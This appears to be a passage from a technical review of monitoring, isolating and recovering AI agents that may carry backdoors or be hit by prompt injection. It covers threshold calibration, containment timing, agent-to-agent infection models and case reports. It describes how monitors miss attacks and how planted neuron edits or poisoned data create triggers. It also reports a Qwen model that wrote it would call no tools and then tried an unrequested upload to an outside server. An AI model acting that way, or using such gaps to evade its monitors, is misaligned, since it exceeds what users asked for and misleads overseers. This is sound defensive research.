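Other monitors have the opposite problem of thresholds that end up too low. *MEMSAD* (2026) looks for poisoned records in an agent's memory. Its AUROC against one attack was 0.914 whichever queries the team used to set its threshold, but it flagged 13.8% of harmless records with queries from the right subject area and 95.4% with random queries. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) moved probes of hidden states between 20 subject areas. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set for 5% false positives typically gave 7%, but it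 gave at least 26% in the worst 5% of pairings.

Raising the threshold until the false alarms stop can hide missed attacks, because an operator also expects silence when nobody is attacking. A threshold that is too low is easier to notice because it floods the operator with alarms. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that produced no alarms on 192 harmless calibration replies still flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies, and 35.9% of another's, after the wording of the requests and the format of the sources changed. For the first model, the higher threshold had also cut the number of real cases caught from 11 of 19 to one.

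One remedy is to set a new threshold using clean runs from the new environment. A moving baseline would do this automatically, but it has the weakness against gradual attacks already described. Even with a good AUROC, a usable threshold may not exist. If 13.6% of safe runs scored above every attack and the rest scored below every attack, the AUROC would be 0.864, but no threshold with a false-positive rate under 13.6% would catch any attacks.

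In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor that reads an agent's hidden states just after the agent has read an injected instruction, and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. The agent attempted each task ten times. The monitor's AUROC was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to raise false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which an attempt went wrong. Thresholds meant for 10% produced false alarms in 18.7% to 20% of cases. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and considers the test too small to settle the monitor's value, though missing all 38 is hard to explain by bad luck alone.

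Resetting a threshold also takes more clean data than an operator may have just after adding a tool. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 10%, the operator needs at least 29 independent clean runs, or 59 for a rate of 5%. Several attempts at one task do not count as independent runs. In another of Gao's tests, the monitor ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but there were only 23 independent clean cases for calibration. That was too few to certify even a 10% rate, so Gao's procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms.

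## Isolating an agent, and when one step is enough

An alarm prevents harm only if something stops the agent before its action takes effect. Stopping the agent at a single step is enough if the harness holds each action until the monitor has checked it, the agent cannot bypass the harness, and no earlier step has spread the backdoor or leaked a credential. Researchers have tested several ways of isolating, replacing or restoring a compromised agent, but none of the experiments described below used a backdoor in the model's weights. Such a backdoor survives a restart of the agent.

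### The timing condition

Isolation prevents the harm if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{enforce}} < t_{\text{effect}}$$

Here $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the time from activation to the alarm, $t_{\text{enforce}}$ is the time from the alarm until the agent can no longer act, and $t_{\text{effect}}$ is the time from activation until the harmful action takes effect. Enforcement includes delivering the alarm, deciding what to do, closing connections and waiting for other systems to reject the agent's credentials.

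Suppose a monitor reads an agent's logs in batches and takes 15 seconds to raise an alarm, and a script takes another 45 seconds to disable the agent's account. At 2 seconds a step, the agent completes 30 steps in those 60 seconds. If it uploads passwords in the first step, isolation can only prevent further harm. Even if the response were ten times faster, the agent would still complete three steps.

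To stop the first harmful action, detection and enforcement together must take less than one step and finish before the harness executes the action. If the model spends 1.5 seconds of a 2-second step writing its tool call, the monitor and the harness have a total of 1.5 seconds to detect and block it.

Attacks that need several steps allow more time. The faster detector in Fernandez Arias and colleagues' experiment left a median of 12 steps, or 24 seconds at two seconds per step. That is ample time for an automatic stop but too little for the 45-second script.

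Average response times can be misleading. A response that takes one second on average but more than 1.5 seconds in 5% of cases will be too late in those cases, however good the detector is. If the monitor catches 97% of activations and the response is in time for 95% of those, the operator contains about 92% of all activations.

### Holding an action or checking it in parallel

If the harness holds each action until the check is finished, the action cannot take effect before the alarm. This satisfies the timing condition for every activation the monitor detects, however slow the monitor is, but it also delays clean steps. The *SilentCall* monitor takes roughly 200 milliseconds per call in ordinary work, so it would add about 10 seconds to a run of 50 calls.

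Holding also makes the agent dependent on the monitor. If the monitor crashes, the harness must either stop all work or let unchecked actions through. Letting them through would allow an attacker to bypass the check by crashing or overloading the monitor, so the harness should block by default.

With parallel checking, the harness carries out the action while the monitor is still working. Clean steps take no longer, but a fast action can finish before the check does. IDEA's full audit takes 0.79 seconds, which is long enough for a click to take effect. Monitors that finish before the model writes its first token avoid this problem, because the harness can have the result before there is an action to carry out.

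An operator can use both approaches, choosing between them based on what each action could do. Reading a file inside the agent's own workspace harms nobody until the contents leave, so the harness can check the read in parallel and wait for the result before allowing the next outbound call. The harness should hold uploads, messages, deletions, payments and writes to shared memory until it has checked them, because others can see or act on their effects immediately.

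### Other conditions for containment in one step

Enforcement has to lie outside the agent. A startup instruction such as "stop work when you receive a halt message" works only if the model follows it, and a triggered model may not. Matsuoka therefore separates the settings an agent can change or interpret from an independent monitor that controls its access. The monitor also has to cover every route to the same effect. If the harness blocks the email tool but the agent can still run shell commands, it may be able to send the email from the command line.

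Isolating the agent is enough only if it has not already passed anything harmful to shared memory or to other agents. Suppose a triggered agent stores a false bank account number in shared notes at step 5, and the monitor raises an alarm at step 9. Isolation stops the agent, but another agent may read the note next week and pay the attacker. A scheduled job that the agent created would also keep running after the agent stops.

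Isolating one copy of an agent is enough only if no other running copy has the same backdoor. Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a coding agent whose trigger is a date. All 200 activate on the same day, so isolating one leaves 199 running. A monitor with IDEA's average detection rate of 97.2% would miss five or six of them on average. If its errors were independent, it would have about a 0.3% chance of catching all 200. When one copy sets off an alarm, the company should therefore decide what to do about the others.

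Finally, the operator has to revoke the agent's credentials at once. If the agent has already sent an access token to an outside server, whoever holds the token can keep using it after the agent is stopped. A token that remains valid for an hour gives the attacker as much time as the agent takes for 1,800 steps. Revocation is simpler if each agent has its own credentials, since revoking a shared credential also disables the clean agents that use it.

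If the harness holds and blocks the first harmful action, nothing has leaked or spread, and one step is enough for that copy. But the operator rarely knows that the blocked action was the first, because the monitor may have missed an earlier activation in the same run. An alarm is therefore also a reason to review what the agent has already done.

### DynaTrust: isolation after trust runs out

Some systems wait for repeated evidence before they isolate an agent. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for groups of agents that work together on code. Each agent starts with a trust score of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

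1. **Screening.** A small language model reads each instruction that one agent sends to another and lets clearly harmless ones through.
2. **Jury.** For the rest, the system selects other agents with suitable roles and high trust scores. Each gives the instruction a risk score and states how confident it is. A risk score above 0.85 counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful.
3. **Verdict.** The system weights each vote by the juror's trust and confidence, then passes or blocks the instruction.
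4. **Trust update.** The sender's trust is

$$T = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ grows with each safe instruction and $\beta$ grows by a much larger amount with each unsafe one.

5. **Isolation.** If trust falls below 0.3, the system cuts all the agent's connections and starts a replica in its place. The replica has the same role, an empty memory and a fresh trust score.

An agent with a long record of good behaviour takes longer to isolate. Suppose a safe instruction adds 1 to $\alpha$ and an unsafe one adds 10 to $\beta$. If an agent has sent 10 safe instructions, its score falls to 0.5 after one unsafe instruction, 0.33 after two and 0.25 after three, so it is isolated after the third. An agent that has sent 60 safe instructions is isolated only after 15 unsafe ones. This method is poorly suited to backdoors, because a backdoored agent may send safe instructions for months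 before its trigger appears.

In a case study, Li and colleagues followed a compromised agent through a 100-turn workload that included 20 attacks. Its trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered afterwards. The system isolated the agent only at turn 69, when the score reached 0.226. The earlier attacks did not necessarily succeed, because the jury can block an instruction without isolating the sender. The jury's verdict therefore protects against a single harmful action, and isolation limits what a persistent attacker can do later.

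The main experiment covered four frameworks for building groups of agents and five language models, with five harmless coding tasks for every attack. The table gives the averages.

| Response | Attacks stopped | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | none |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The share of attacks stopped leaves out the roughly 7% that the models refused without help. Trust history accounts for much of DynaTrust's advantage. Without trust history but with its other parts intact, the system stopped about 80% of attacks on average and flagged about 6.6% of harmless tasks.

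Immediate isolation would let through 52 attacks in 1,000, and DynaTrust would let through 76. The extra 24 are worth accepting if the attacks only waste an agent's time, because DynaTrust completes far more work. An operator might prefer immediate isolation when a single attack could leak every customer's data.

The jury also has a weakness that Li and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that colluding agents could outvote the honest ones. If all the agents run the same backdoored model, the jury could fail without collusion, because the jurors read the suspicious instruction and a trigger inside it could activate them too.

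### Whether the replica carries the backdoor

A replica that runs the same weights as the original agent would carry any backdoor in them. DynaTrust's replica keeps the agent's role and drops its memory, but Li and colleagues do not discuss whether it should run on a different model. Their experiments could not have exposed this problem because the backdoor was not in the weights. They simulated compromised agents by having some of the coding agents pass on malicious instructions or code written by another model.

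If the backdoor is in the model's weights, replacing the agent could make matters worse, because the same model would return with a fresh trust score and could serve as a juror again. If the trigger were a date that had already passed, the replica would activate as soon as it started work.

Starting the replica with an empty memory removes a backdoor stored in the agent's private notes. If the harmful record is in a shared database, the replica will retrieve it like any other agent. A poisoned tool will affect the replica once it connects to that tool. To be safe from backdoors in the model, memory and tools, the replica needs a model from an independent source, a clean memory and freshly installed tools. Two models fine-tuned from the same base may not be independent, because both could have inherited the backdoor. A company would also need to test the substitute in advance, because a different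 model may do the job worse.

### AcMAS: restoring an agent instead of removing it

Removing an agent can stop the whole group's work if the others depend on it. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, try to correct the agent's hidden state and keep it running. Their system, AcMAS, first averages hidden states from clean runs, after scaling each to length 1. It then reads the last layer at the final token of each new reply. The distance $\delta$ works like Zanbaghi and colleagues' drift score: it is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new hidden state $h$ and the clean average $\mu$. If $\delta$ exceeds 0.12, the agent writes its reply again with a corrected state:

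$$\tilde h = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12}\right)$$

The correction grows with the distance. At a distance of 0.13, $\lambda$ is about 0.04 and the state hardly changes. At a distance of 0.20, $\lambda$ is about 0.35. At a distance of 0.35 or more, the clean average completely replaces the state, including any information it held about the task. The team chose this 0.35 cutoff using examples of attacks, which an operator may not have.

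Xu and colleagues tested prompt injections, manipulated tool outputs and poisoned memories on groups of agents. Without a defence, 85% to 91% of attacks succeeded. With the AcMAS defence, 2% to 5% succeeded, and the groups finished 96% to 100% of their tasks. With G-Safeguard, which isolates suspicious agents, 6% to 19% of attacks succeeded, and the groups finished 68% to 90% of their tasks.

That comparison also reflects how well each system detects attacks. To test the response separately, the team kept AcMAS's detector but isolated agents instead of correcting them. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, task completion fell from 98% to 68% and attack success rose from 5% to 15%. Five specialised agents worked in a chain on each question, and removing any one of them broke it. The 68% and 15% figures are identical to G-Safeguard's on the same task, which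 is surprising because G-Safeguard's detector is much less accurate.

A task counts as completed here if the group produced a final output, even a wrong one. Xu and colleagues also report that correction restored nearly all of the groups' accuracy on the three datasets where they measured it.

Detection takes about 3 milliseconds per reply and correction another 185 milliseconds. The correction time seems low, because correction involves writing the reply again, and writing a reply took about 1.5 seconds. Both steps happen after the agent has finished its original reply, so the harness would have to hold any tool call in that reply until AcMAS had checked it.

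None of these attacks used a backdoor in the model's weights, and evidence from *Ghost Hunt* suggests steering might not disable one. The trigger also stays in the context, so a corrected agent needs closer monitoring than a replaced one.

When agents work in synchronised rounds, AcMAS also updates its clean average after each round, weighting the old average at 70% and the agents it has just classified as normal at 30%. After seven rounds, the original average has a weight of 8%. This moving baseline has the weakness against gradual change that Helm and colleagues described. Xu and colleagues leave attacks that use gradual change to future work.

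### The cost of a false alarm

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what the response does to a clean agent.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on a real weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | A retry or a question to the user | Stops that action only |
| Correct the hidden state | A short delay and a changed reply | Untested |
| Isolate and replace | The agent's working memory | Returns if the replica runs the same model |
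| Isolate without replacing | The agent's work, and perhaps the whole group's | Stops that copy |
| Stop every copy | All current work | Stops all copies |

DynaTrust's results show roughly how much difference a replica makes. Immediate isolation flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks and lowered task completion by 18.9 percentage points, or slightly more than one lost task per false alarm. DynaTrust flagged 2.2% and lowered completion by 0.5 points, or about a quarter of a lost task per false alarm. Both groups were under attack, so false alarms may not explain the whole loss.

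AcMAS makes each false alarm less harmful but raises many of them. It flagged 4% to 7% of clean cases. At a 5% rate, if errors are independent, a run in which five agents each write four replies would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. That would be intolerable if every alarm removed an agent, but it may be acceptable if most alarms only adjust a reply slightly. Xu and colleagues measured task completion under attack but did not separately measure how much correction damages clean replies.

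An operator can compare costs directly. Let $p$ be the share of alarms that are real, $H$ the harm that isolation prevents when an alarm is real, and $C$ the cost of isolating a clean agent. Isolation is worthwhile if

$$pH > (1-p)C$$

In the earlier example, about 1% of alarms were real, so $H$ has to be at least about 100 times $C$. Stolen credentials could easily do 100 times as much harm as interrupting one task, but they might not do 100 times as much harm as losing a day's work by 200 agents.

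Stopping every copy after a single alarm is impractical. If 200 copies each take a step every 2 seconds, a false-positive rate of 1% per step produces one false alarm every second. Counting alarms across copies works better for a shared trigger such as a date. On clean steps, about two of the 200 copies would raise an alarm at the same time, while a date trigger would set off alarms in nearly all of them. If the rule is to stop the whole fleet when 20 copies raise alarms in the same step, independent false alarms would almost never stop it. A harmless change that affects every copy, such as a new tool, could still do so, and the rule would miss a trigger sent to only one agent.

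### How fast removal must be when agents infect one another

Some attacks copy themselves from agent to agent, for example through a message that makes each recipient store and forward it. The operator then has to remove infected agents faster than they infect others. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models this spread as an epidemic. In each cycle of interaction, an infected agent contacts $k$ others and infects each with probability $q$. The operator cleans a share $\gamma$ of infected agents per cycle, and a cleaned agent can become infected again.

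The model runs in continuous time, so the team converts these amounts per cycle into rates:

$$\beta_c = \ln(1+kq), \qquad \gamma_c = -\ln(1-\gamma), \qquad R = \frac{\beta_c}{\gamma_c}$$

The conversion is correct. If the operator removes nobody, one infected agent becomes $1+kq$ infected agents after a cycle, and growth at the rate $\beta_c$ gives $e^{\beta_c} = 1+kq$. If nobody new becomes infected, a share $1-\gamma$ remains, and $e^{-\gamma_c} = 1-\gamma$. The reproduction number $R$ compares the two rates, and the infection dies out if it is below one. That requires

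$$(1+kq)(1-\gamma) < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma > \frac{kq}{1+kq}$$

Infection probabilities in the team's tests ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the language model, and averaged 0.63. The table shows the share of infected agents the operator has to remove in each cycle.

| Contacts per cycle | Infection probability 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 39% | 46% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 63% |
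| 5 | 67% | 76% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues tested removing only 5% or 50% of infected agents per cycle. With five contacts, 95% to 97% of agents remained infected in the long run at 5% removal, and 37% to 58% at 50% removal. Their formulas imply that more frequent cleaning can contain the outbreak by itself if the operator removes between two-thirds and four-fifths of infected agents per cycle, although they conclude that it cannot. Few operators could remove that many by hand. Cutting contacts from five to one lowers the required share to between 29% and 46%.

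These thresholds assume that removal also reaches agents infected during the same cycle. If each sweep finds only the agents that were infected when the cycle began, the number of infected agents is multiplied by $kq + 1 - \gamma$ each cycle. With five contacts and an infection probability of 0.40, infections would double every cycle even if every sweep were perfect, so removal has to be fast as well as thorough. In the continuous model, the average time to removal has to be below $1/\beta_c$, which is 0.91 cycles at an infection probability of 0.40 and 0.61 cycles at 0.84. If agents exchange messages once an hour, those limits are 55 and 36 minutes. If agents exchange messages at every 2-second step, both limits are less than 2 seconds.

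The model treats all agents as equally connected, and five contacts per cycle is an assumption. Real groups are less uniform, and an average can hide an outbreak. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two kinds of agent. Each infected networked agent infects 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones before removal. Each infected isolated agent infects 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 other isolated ones. Neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone, but infections between the two kinds raise the overall reproduction number to 1.09. Removing every infected agent about 9% sooner would bring this number below one, because each agent would have less time to infect others.

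The epidemic model applies to instructions that agents pass on through messages, memory or shared files. A backdoor in a model's weights does not need to spread this way, because every copy of the model has it from the start.

### From alert to quarantine in the Agent Status Protocol

In a large group of agents, the monitor that detects a problem may not control the tools, the messages or the task queue. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common way to report an agent's state to all the components that need it. The October 2026 draft is version 0.1, and no standards body has approved it. Agents and monitors send short messages to a status server, which passes each change to dashboards, task schedulers and other subscribers.

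The path from an alert to quarantine has three stages:

1. A monitoring agent detects a suspected threat and sets the agent's status to "under review", with a short reason such as a suspected prompt injection.
2. A coordinating agent receives the change, compares it with other alerts and with the agent's recent state, and may question the agent. It then changes the status to "quarantined", "sandboxed" (which means reduced permissions) or back to "normal".
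3. Other components act on the decision. The component that manages the conversation withdraws the agent's turn to speak, and schedulers stop sending it tasks.

An agent cannot clear a restriction that a monitor or the operator has placed on it, and a monitor cannot clear one set by the operator or by the coordinator acting for the operator. This matters because a compromised agent can keep sending valid reports that it is healthy. Monitors also report their own status, so a monitor's failure is visible. The draft recommends that the coordinator respond to such a failure, for example by reducing the permissions of the agents the failed monitor was watching.

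ASP reports a quarantine but does not enforce it. If the harness ignores the status, a quarantined agent can keep calling its tools. The operator may also revoke the credential the agent uses to report to the status server, but the agent keeps its access to files, email and cloud services until the operator separately revokes the credentials for those.

Gosmar and colleagues have not measured the time from alert to quarantine, and they list it for future experiments. All three stages count toward enforcement time. If components wait for the coordinator's decision, the agent can keep acting while the coordinator compares alerts. A harness could avoid this by holding all the agent's actions as soon as its status changes to "under review". A false alarm would then delay the agent only until the coordinator clears it.

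ASP also detects agents that fall silent, but more slowly. Each agent sends a signal at an interval it declares, and the server marks the agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals without a signal. With a 10-second interval, that takes 25 seconds, enough for 12 steps at 2 seconds each. With the longest permitted interval, 300 seconds, it takes 750 seconds, enough for 375 steps.

### When the trigger is unknown

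After isolating the agent, an operator may still not know what activated it or where the backdoor is. The operator then can't filter out the trigger, and any other agent may be about to encounter it. Matsuoka recommends removing the agents' ability to cause harm before looking for the cause. The operator revokes the credentials of agents and automated processes, blocks outgoing connections, turns off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, makes shared storage read-only, and isolates affected machines.

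Matsuoka also works out which combinations of measures would block a destructive attack on a whole population of agents. A backdoor can reach many agents through a shared release or through memory poisoned later, and in both cases someone has to deliver the trigger. It can also spread from agent to agent, so blocking the trigger's route is not enough unless the operator stops agents from infecting one another. Removing the agents' authority to act blocks all three routes, which is a good reason to begin with credentials.

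Before changing anything else, the operator should save the external logs and record exactly which model, instructions, tools and memory the agent was using. The operator should then rebuild every part of the system that could contain the backdoor. The table follows Matsuoka's recommendations.

| Possible location | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Install a known-good model and withdraw every version derived from the suspect one |
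| Templates and other files supplied with the model | Reinstall them along with the model |
| Memory and document databases | Rebuild them from records of known origin |
| Startup instructions | Restore a signed copy from storage the agent cannot change |
| Tools, plugins and skills | Uninstall them, rebuild the software environment and replace every credential they could reach |
| Current context | Clear it and quarantine the document or message that carried the trigger |

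Restoring an old copy of the memory database could bring the backdoor back, since the harmful record may be older than the backup. A clean agent can also pick up the backdoor again by synchronising with one that the operator has not yet repaired.

Finding where the backdoor is would spare the operator much of this work. The operator can replay the recorded context in a sealed environment with fake credentials, replacing the model, the memory or the tools one at a time. If the harmful action disappears only when the model is replaced, the backdoor is probably in the weights. Some backdoors respond only occasionally, so one replay is not enough. If a backdoor responds to 8% of triggered inputs, as one did after Zhan and colleagues trained the model further, the operator needs 36 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the harmful action at least once.

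Matsuoka advises restoring network and messaging access gradually, after the operator has replaced the credentials, checked the access rules and run tests with decoy data. At least one backup should be offline or administered separately, because an agent that can delete the company's files may also be able to delete its backups.

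## Case reports from deployed agents

As of December 5, 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a backdoor in a deployed agent's weights had activated. The closest candidate was in October 2026, when a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running in another company's test environment, tried to upload a test string to a server in Beijing. The evidence fits an agent error better than a backdoor.

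Experimenters plant the backdoor themselves, so they know which steps are activations, and they need to know this to calculate a detection rate. They can also repeat the test thousands of times. But they choose the trigger, the harmful action and the harmless tasks, and real attackers and users may choose differently. A case report describes something an agent did outside an experiment and which safeguard, if any, stopped it. It usually covers a single event with an incomplete record and an unknown cause. Case reports also cover only events that somebody noticed, so they leave out any backdoor that worked undetected.

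### An upload that nobody requested

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, published the first-hand account, *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, on October 26, 2026. The company was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that Alibaba lets anyone download and run, on a Microsoft benchmark of security-analysis tasks. It asked the agent for a rule to detect when malware is downloaded with curl, a command-line transfer tool, and then run.

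Instead of writing the rule, the agent listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then issued a command to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would not call any tools. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the command did not include the file list or the network settings. The upload would therefore have leaked no secrets even if it had gone through. Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 across its evaluations, and when it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule. Cohere estimated that this rate could mean up to 100 attempts a week for a service handling 10 million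 agent actions, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. A model trained in environments built on Alibaba's cloud might occasionally repeat an upload it had learned there. Some developers suggested instead that the agent was generating test activity for its detection rule. Franzen notes that the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution, not an upload, which weakens that explanation.

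Cohere's account warrants caution. Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's, and it published no results for other models in the same test. According to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), the one record Cohere released ends before the result of the upload command. When Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat, queried the storage address, the service returned a message that it did not exist, though it may have existed when Cohere ran the test. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), summarising a TechCrunch story, reports that an initial sceptic went through the records and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

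Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by October 27, and no later reply is known.

### What happens when someone starts the command

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cohere looked for a trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an internal address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

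These percentages cannot be compared with the rate of one in 100,000 because they measure how the model finishes a network command that someone else has started. The starting text strongly influenced the result, which jumped from 4% to 92% after one small addition. The percentages are still useful to an operator, who can block the address that hands out access keys.

### Check Point's 64 replays

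Check Point, which sells security products, including some for AI agents, published its own test on October 29 in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the recorded command 64 times, starting each replay just after the test string and letting the model fill in the destination. The replays produced 52 different hosts, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). Some looked like local machines, and others were not valid addresses.

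The 64 replays produced 52 different hosts, so no single host can have appeared more than 13 times, or in about 20% of replays. A working backdoor that steals data should use the same host much more often, because the attacker has to control the destination. In *SilentCall*, for comparison, the malicious command was identical every time. The replays are good evidence against a backdoor that reliably sends data to one fixed address in this context.

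The replays are much weaker evidence about why the agent decided to upload anything, because each one started after the model had already begun the tool call, a limit that Check Point acknowledges. They would look much the same if a poorly learned backdoor had reproduced the decision to upload but garbled the address.

Check Point also started some replays earlier in the command, at the point where the agent checks for transfer tools. Swapping the order of two tools in that check changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. This result does little to separate the two explanations, because a model merely continuing a familiar pattern would be sensitive to such a change, and so would a backdoor whose trigger depends on exact wording.

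A better test would repeatedly run the agent from the original task, before it has written anything, and count how often it attempts an upload. If the rate on this task were one in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 fresh runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Cohere's single clean re-run is therefore the expected result if the behavior is rare. It is also evidence against a prompt trigger that works nearly every time. But a backdoor that responded to only 8% of triggered inputs, like one that Zhan and colleagues measured after further training, would also pass a single re-run 92% of the time.

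The tester would also need to run other models on the same task. If unrelated models attempted similar uploads about as often, a backdoor would not be needed to explain the behavior. Even if only Qwen did so, the cause could be its training environment. Nobody has reported the strongest evidence for a backdoor, which would be either poisoned examples in the training data or a specific trigger that reliably produces the upload and whose removal stops it.

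The harmless test string, the scattered destinations and the clean re-run all make a training artifact the more likely explanation. The upload was still unacceptable, because the user had asked only for a detection rule.

### How the sandbox contained the upload

Cohere's sandbox contained the upload without detecting anything. It had no route to the internet, so the upload could not succeed, however long it took anyone to notice. Cornelißen writes that the incident was discovered only because Cohere could see the blocked calls, which is a good reason for operators to log them.

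A monitor relying on the agent's written reasoning would have had the wrong information, because the agent wrote that there would be no tool calls. A judge comparing the command with the user's request would have had a better chance of flagging the command. Cohere did not report testing either kind of monitor on this run.

The cause matters more for what the operator does next. Wes separates the decision to replace a model from the decision to restrict its permissions, and recommends withholding broad authority from this model while the investigation continues. That seems right, because the attempted upload is enough to justify cutting off outside connections the task does not need, but claiming that Alibaba planted a backdoor would require much stronger evidence.

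### Microsoft's two demonstrations

In November 2026, Microsoft published two research demonstrations of what an attacker could do with a backdoored agent. Neither describes a backdoor that activated in a customer's agent.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 10, 2026) describes backdooring a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. The method, Lazarus, needs no retraining and uses neurons that rarely respond to ordinary input. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes an example in which a change of date makes the agent download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account or storage system. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

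Microsoft proposes auditing the model's weights, because an edit of this kind makes large changes to a few weights, while ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many. Advanced AI agents could find the suspicious edits when asked to look, but reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, as saying that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

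Microsoft recommends this comparison before deployment and after every update. It also advises limiting the damage by giving agents few permissions, restricting outgoing traffic and having a person approve risky tool calls. These measures can stop an activation from causing harm, but Pogorelec reports no method for recognising an activation when it happens, and no detection rate or delay.

A hidden-state monitor might detect such a backdoor well. Neurons that are quiet on clean inputs should stand out when they respond, and LCF, the monitor that compares a model's layers, gives most weight to values that hardly vary on clean prompts. But LCF reads only the last token of the prompt, and a backdoor that uses so few neurons may disturb the hidden state there less than the fine-tuned backdoors in Min and colleagues' tests did. Only an experiment could show which effect matters more.

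Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described a different route into coding agents. The attacker poisons a training dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), and the resulting agent can run the attacker's code. Comparing weights would probably help less here, because training may spread the backdoor across many small changes, and honest fine-tuning also makes many small changes. But both kinds of backdoor have to act through the harness at run time. If the agent proposes a command that downloads and runs unknown code, a tool-call monitor can examine it regardless of how the attacker planted the backdoor.

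### A harmful instruction in Amazon's software

In July 2025, an outsider added an instruction to Amazon Q Developer's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, for the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the extension with this instruction in an official release. Amazon said in its security bulletin that a syntax error had kept the malicious code from running and that the code had changed nothing in customers' systems.

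This was a real compromise of a widely used product, but the instruction was in the software around the model and had no hidden trigger. The model's weights had not changed, so auditing them would have found nothing. A monitor that checks tool calls could have blocked the deletions.

### The public evidence through December 2026

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks on agents by how directly it bears on the real world. Level A covers controlled experiments, such as Microsoft's demonstrations. Level B covers worrying behaviour by a real system or released model where malicious intent has not been established, such as the Qwen incident. Level C requires a confirmed malicious product or a real compromise. The Amazon case probably qualifies, but it did not involve a backdoor in the model's weights.

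Matsuoka reviewed evidence through August 5, 2026, and found no public case in which a hidden rule lay dormant in many agents, a trigger activated it, and the agents did widespread damage. That finding does not by itself rule out a smaller case, such as one activation in one agent. The review also ended before the Qwen incident, so the answer for December 5, 2026 rests partly on the absence of any known report since August, which is weaker evidence than a systematic search.

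The lack of a confirmed case is only modest evidence that activations do not happen. An agent's reply may leave out what it did, and a company that discovers a backdoor may not disclose it. Investigators could also mistake an activation for a prompt injection. To confirm a backdoor in the weights, they would need the exact model and the context it read, and many operators may keep neither.

### What this means for laboratory false-positive rates

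Researchers measure a monitor's false-positive rate on clean steps, so they do not need a real activation. An operator can check a laboratory rate by running the monitor on ordinary work and counting the alarms, as Anthropic did with its employees' tool calls. The detection rate is harder to check because it comes entirely from backdoors that researchers planted. Without a confirmed activation in a deployed agent, nobody can say whether real backdoors would be easier or harder to catch.

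The Qwen incident also makes it less clear what should count as a false alarm. If a monitor had flagged the upload, an operator looking only for backdoors would probably have recorded a false alarm, while an operator trying to stop uploads that users had not requested would have recorded a correct detection. Laboratory tests avoid this problem by labelling every step in advance, but deployed agents also make strange mistakes that fit neither label. Two operators could run the same monitor on the same work and report different false-positive rates.

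Cohere's figure is one of the few measured frequencies for anything resembling an activation, and it is at least ten times lower than the one in 10,000 assumed in the earlier base-rate example. Even if every such upload were an activation, a monitor that flagged 1% of clean calls would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 300,000 clean examples with no false alarms, far more than any of the experiments on backdoored agents used.

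One model's behaviour in one company's tests is a poor guide to how often real backdoors activate. An average frequency may not be informative either, because a backdoor triggered by a date would never activate before that date and could then activate in every run.
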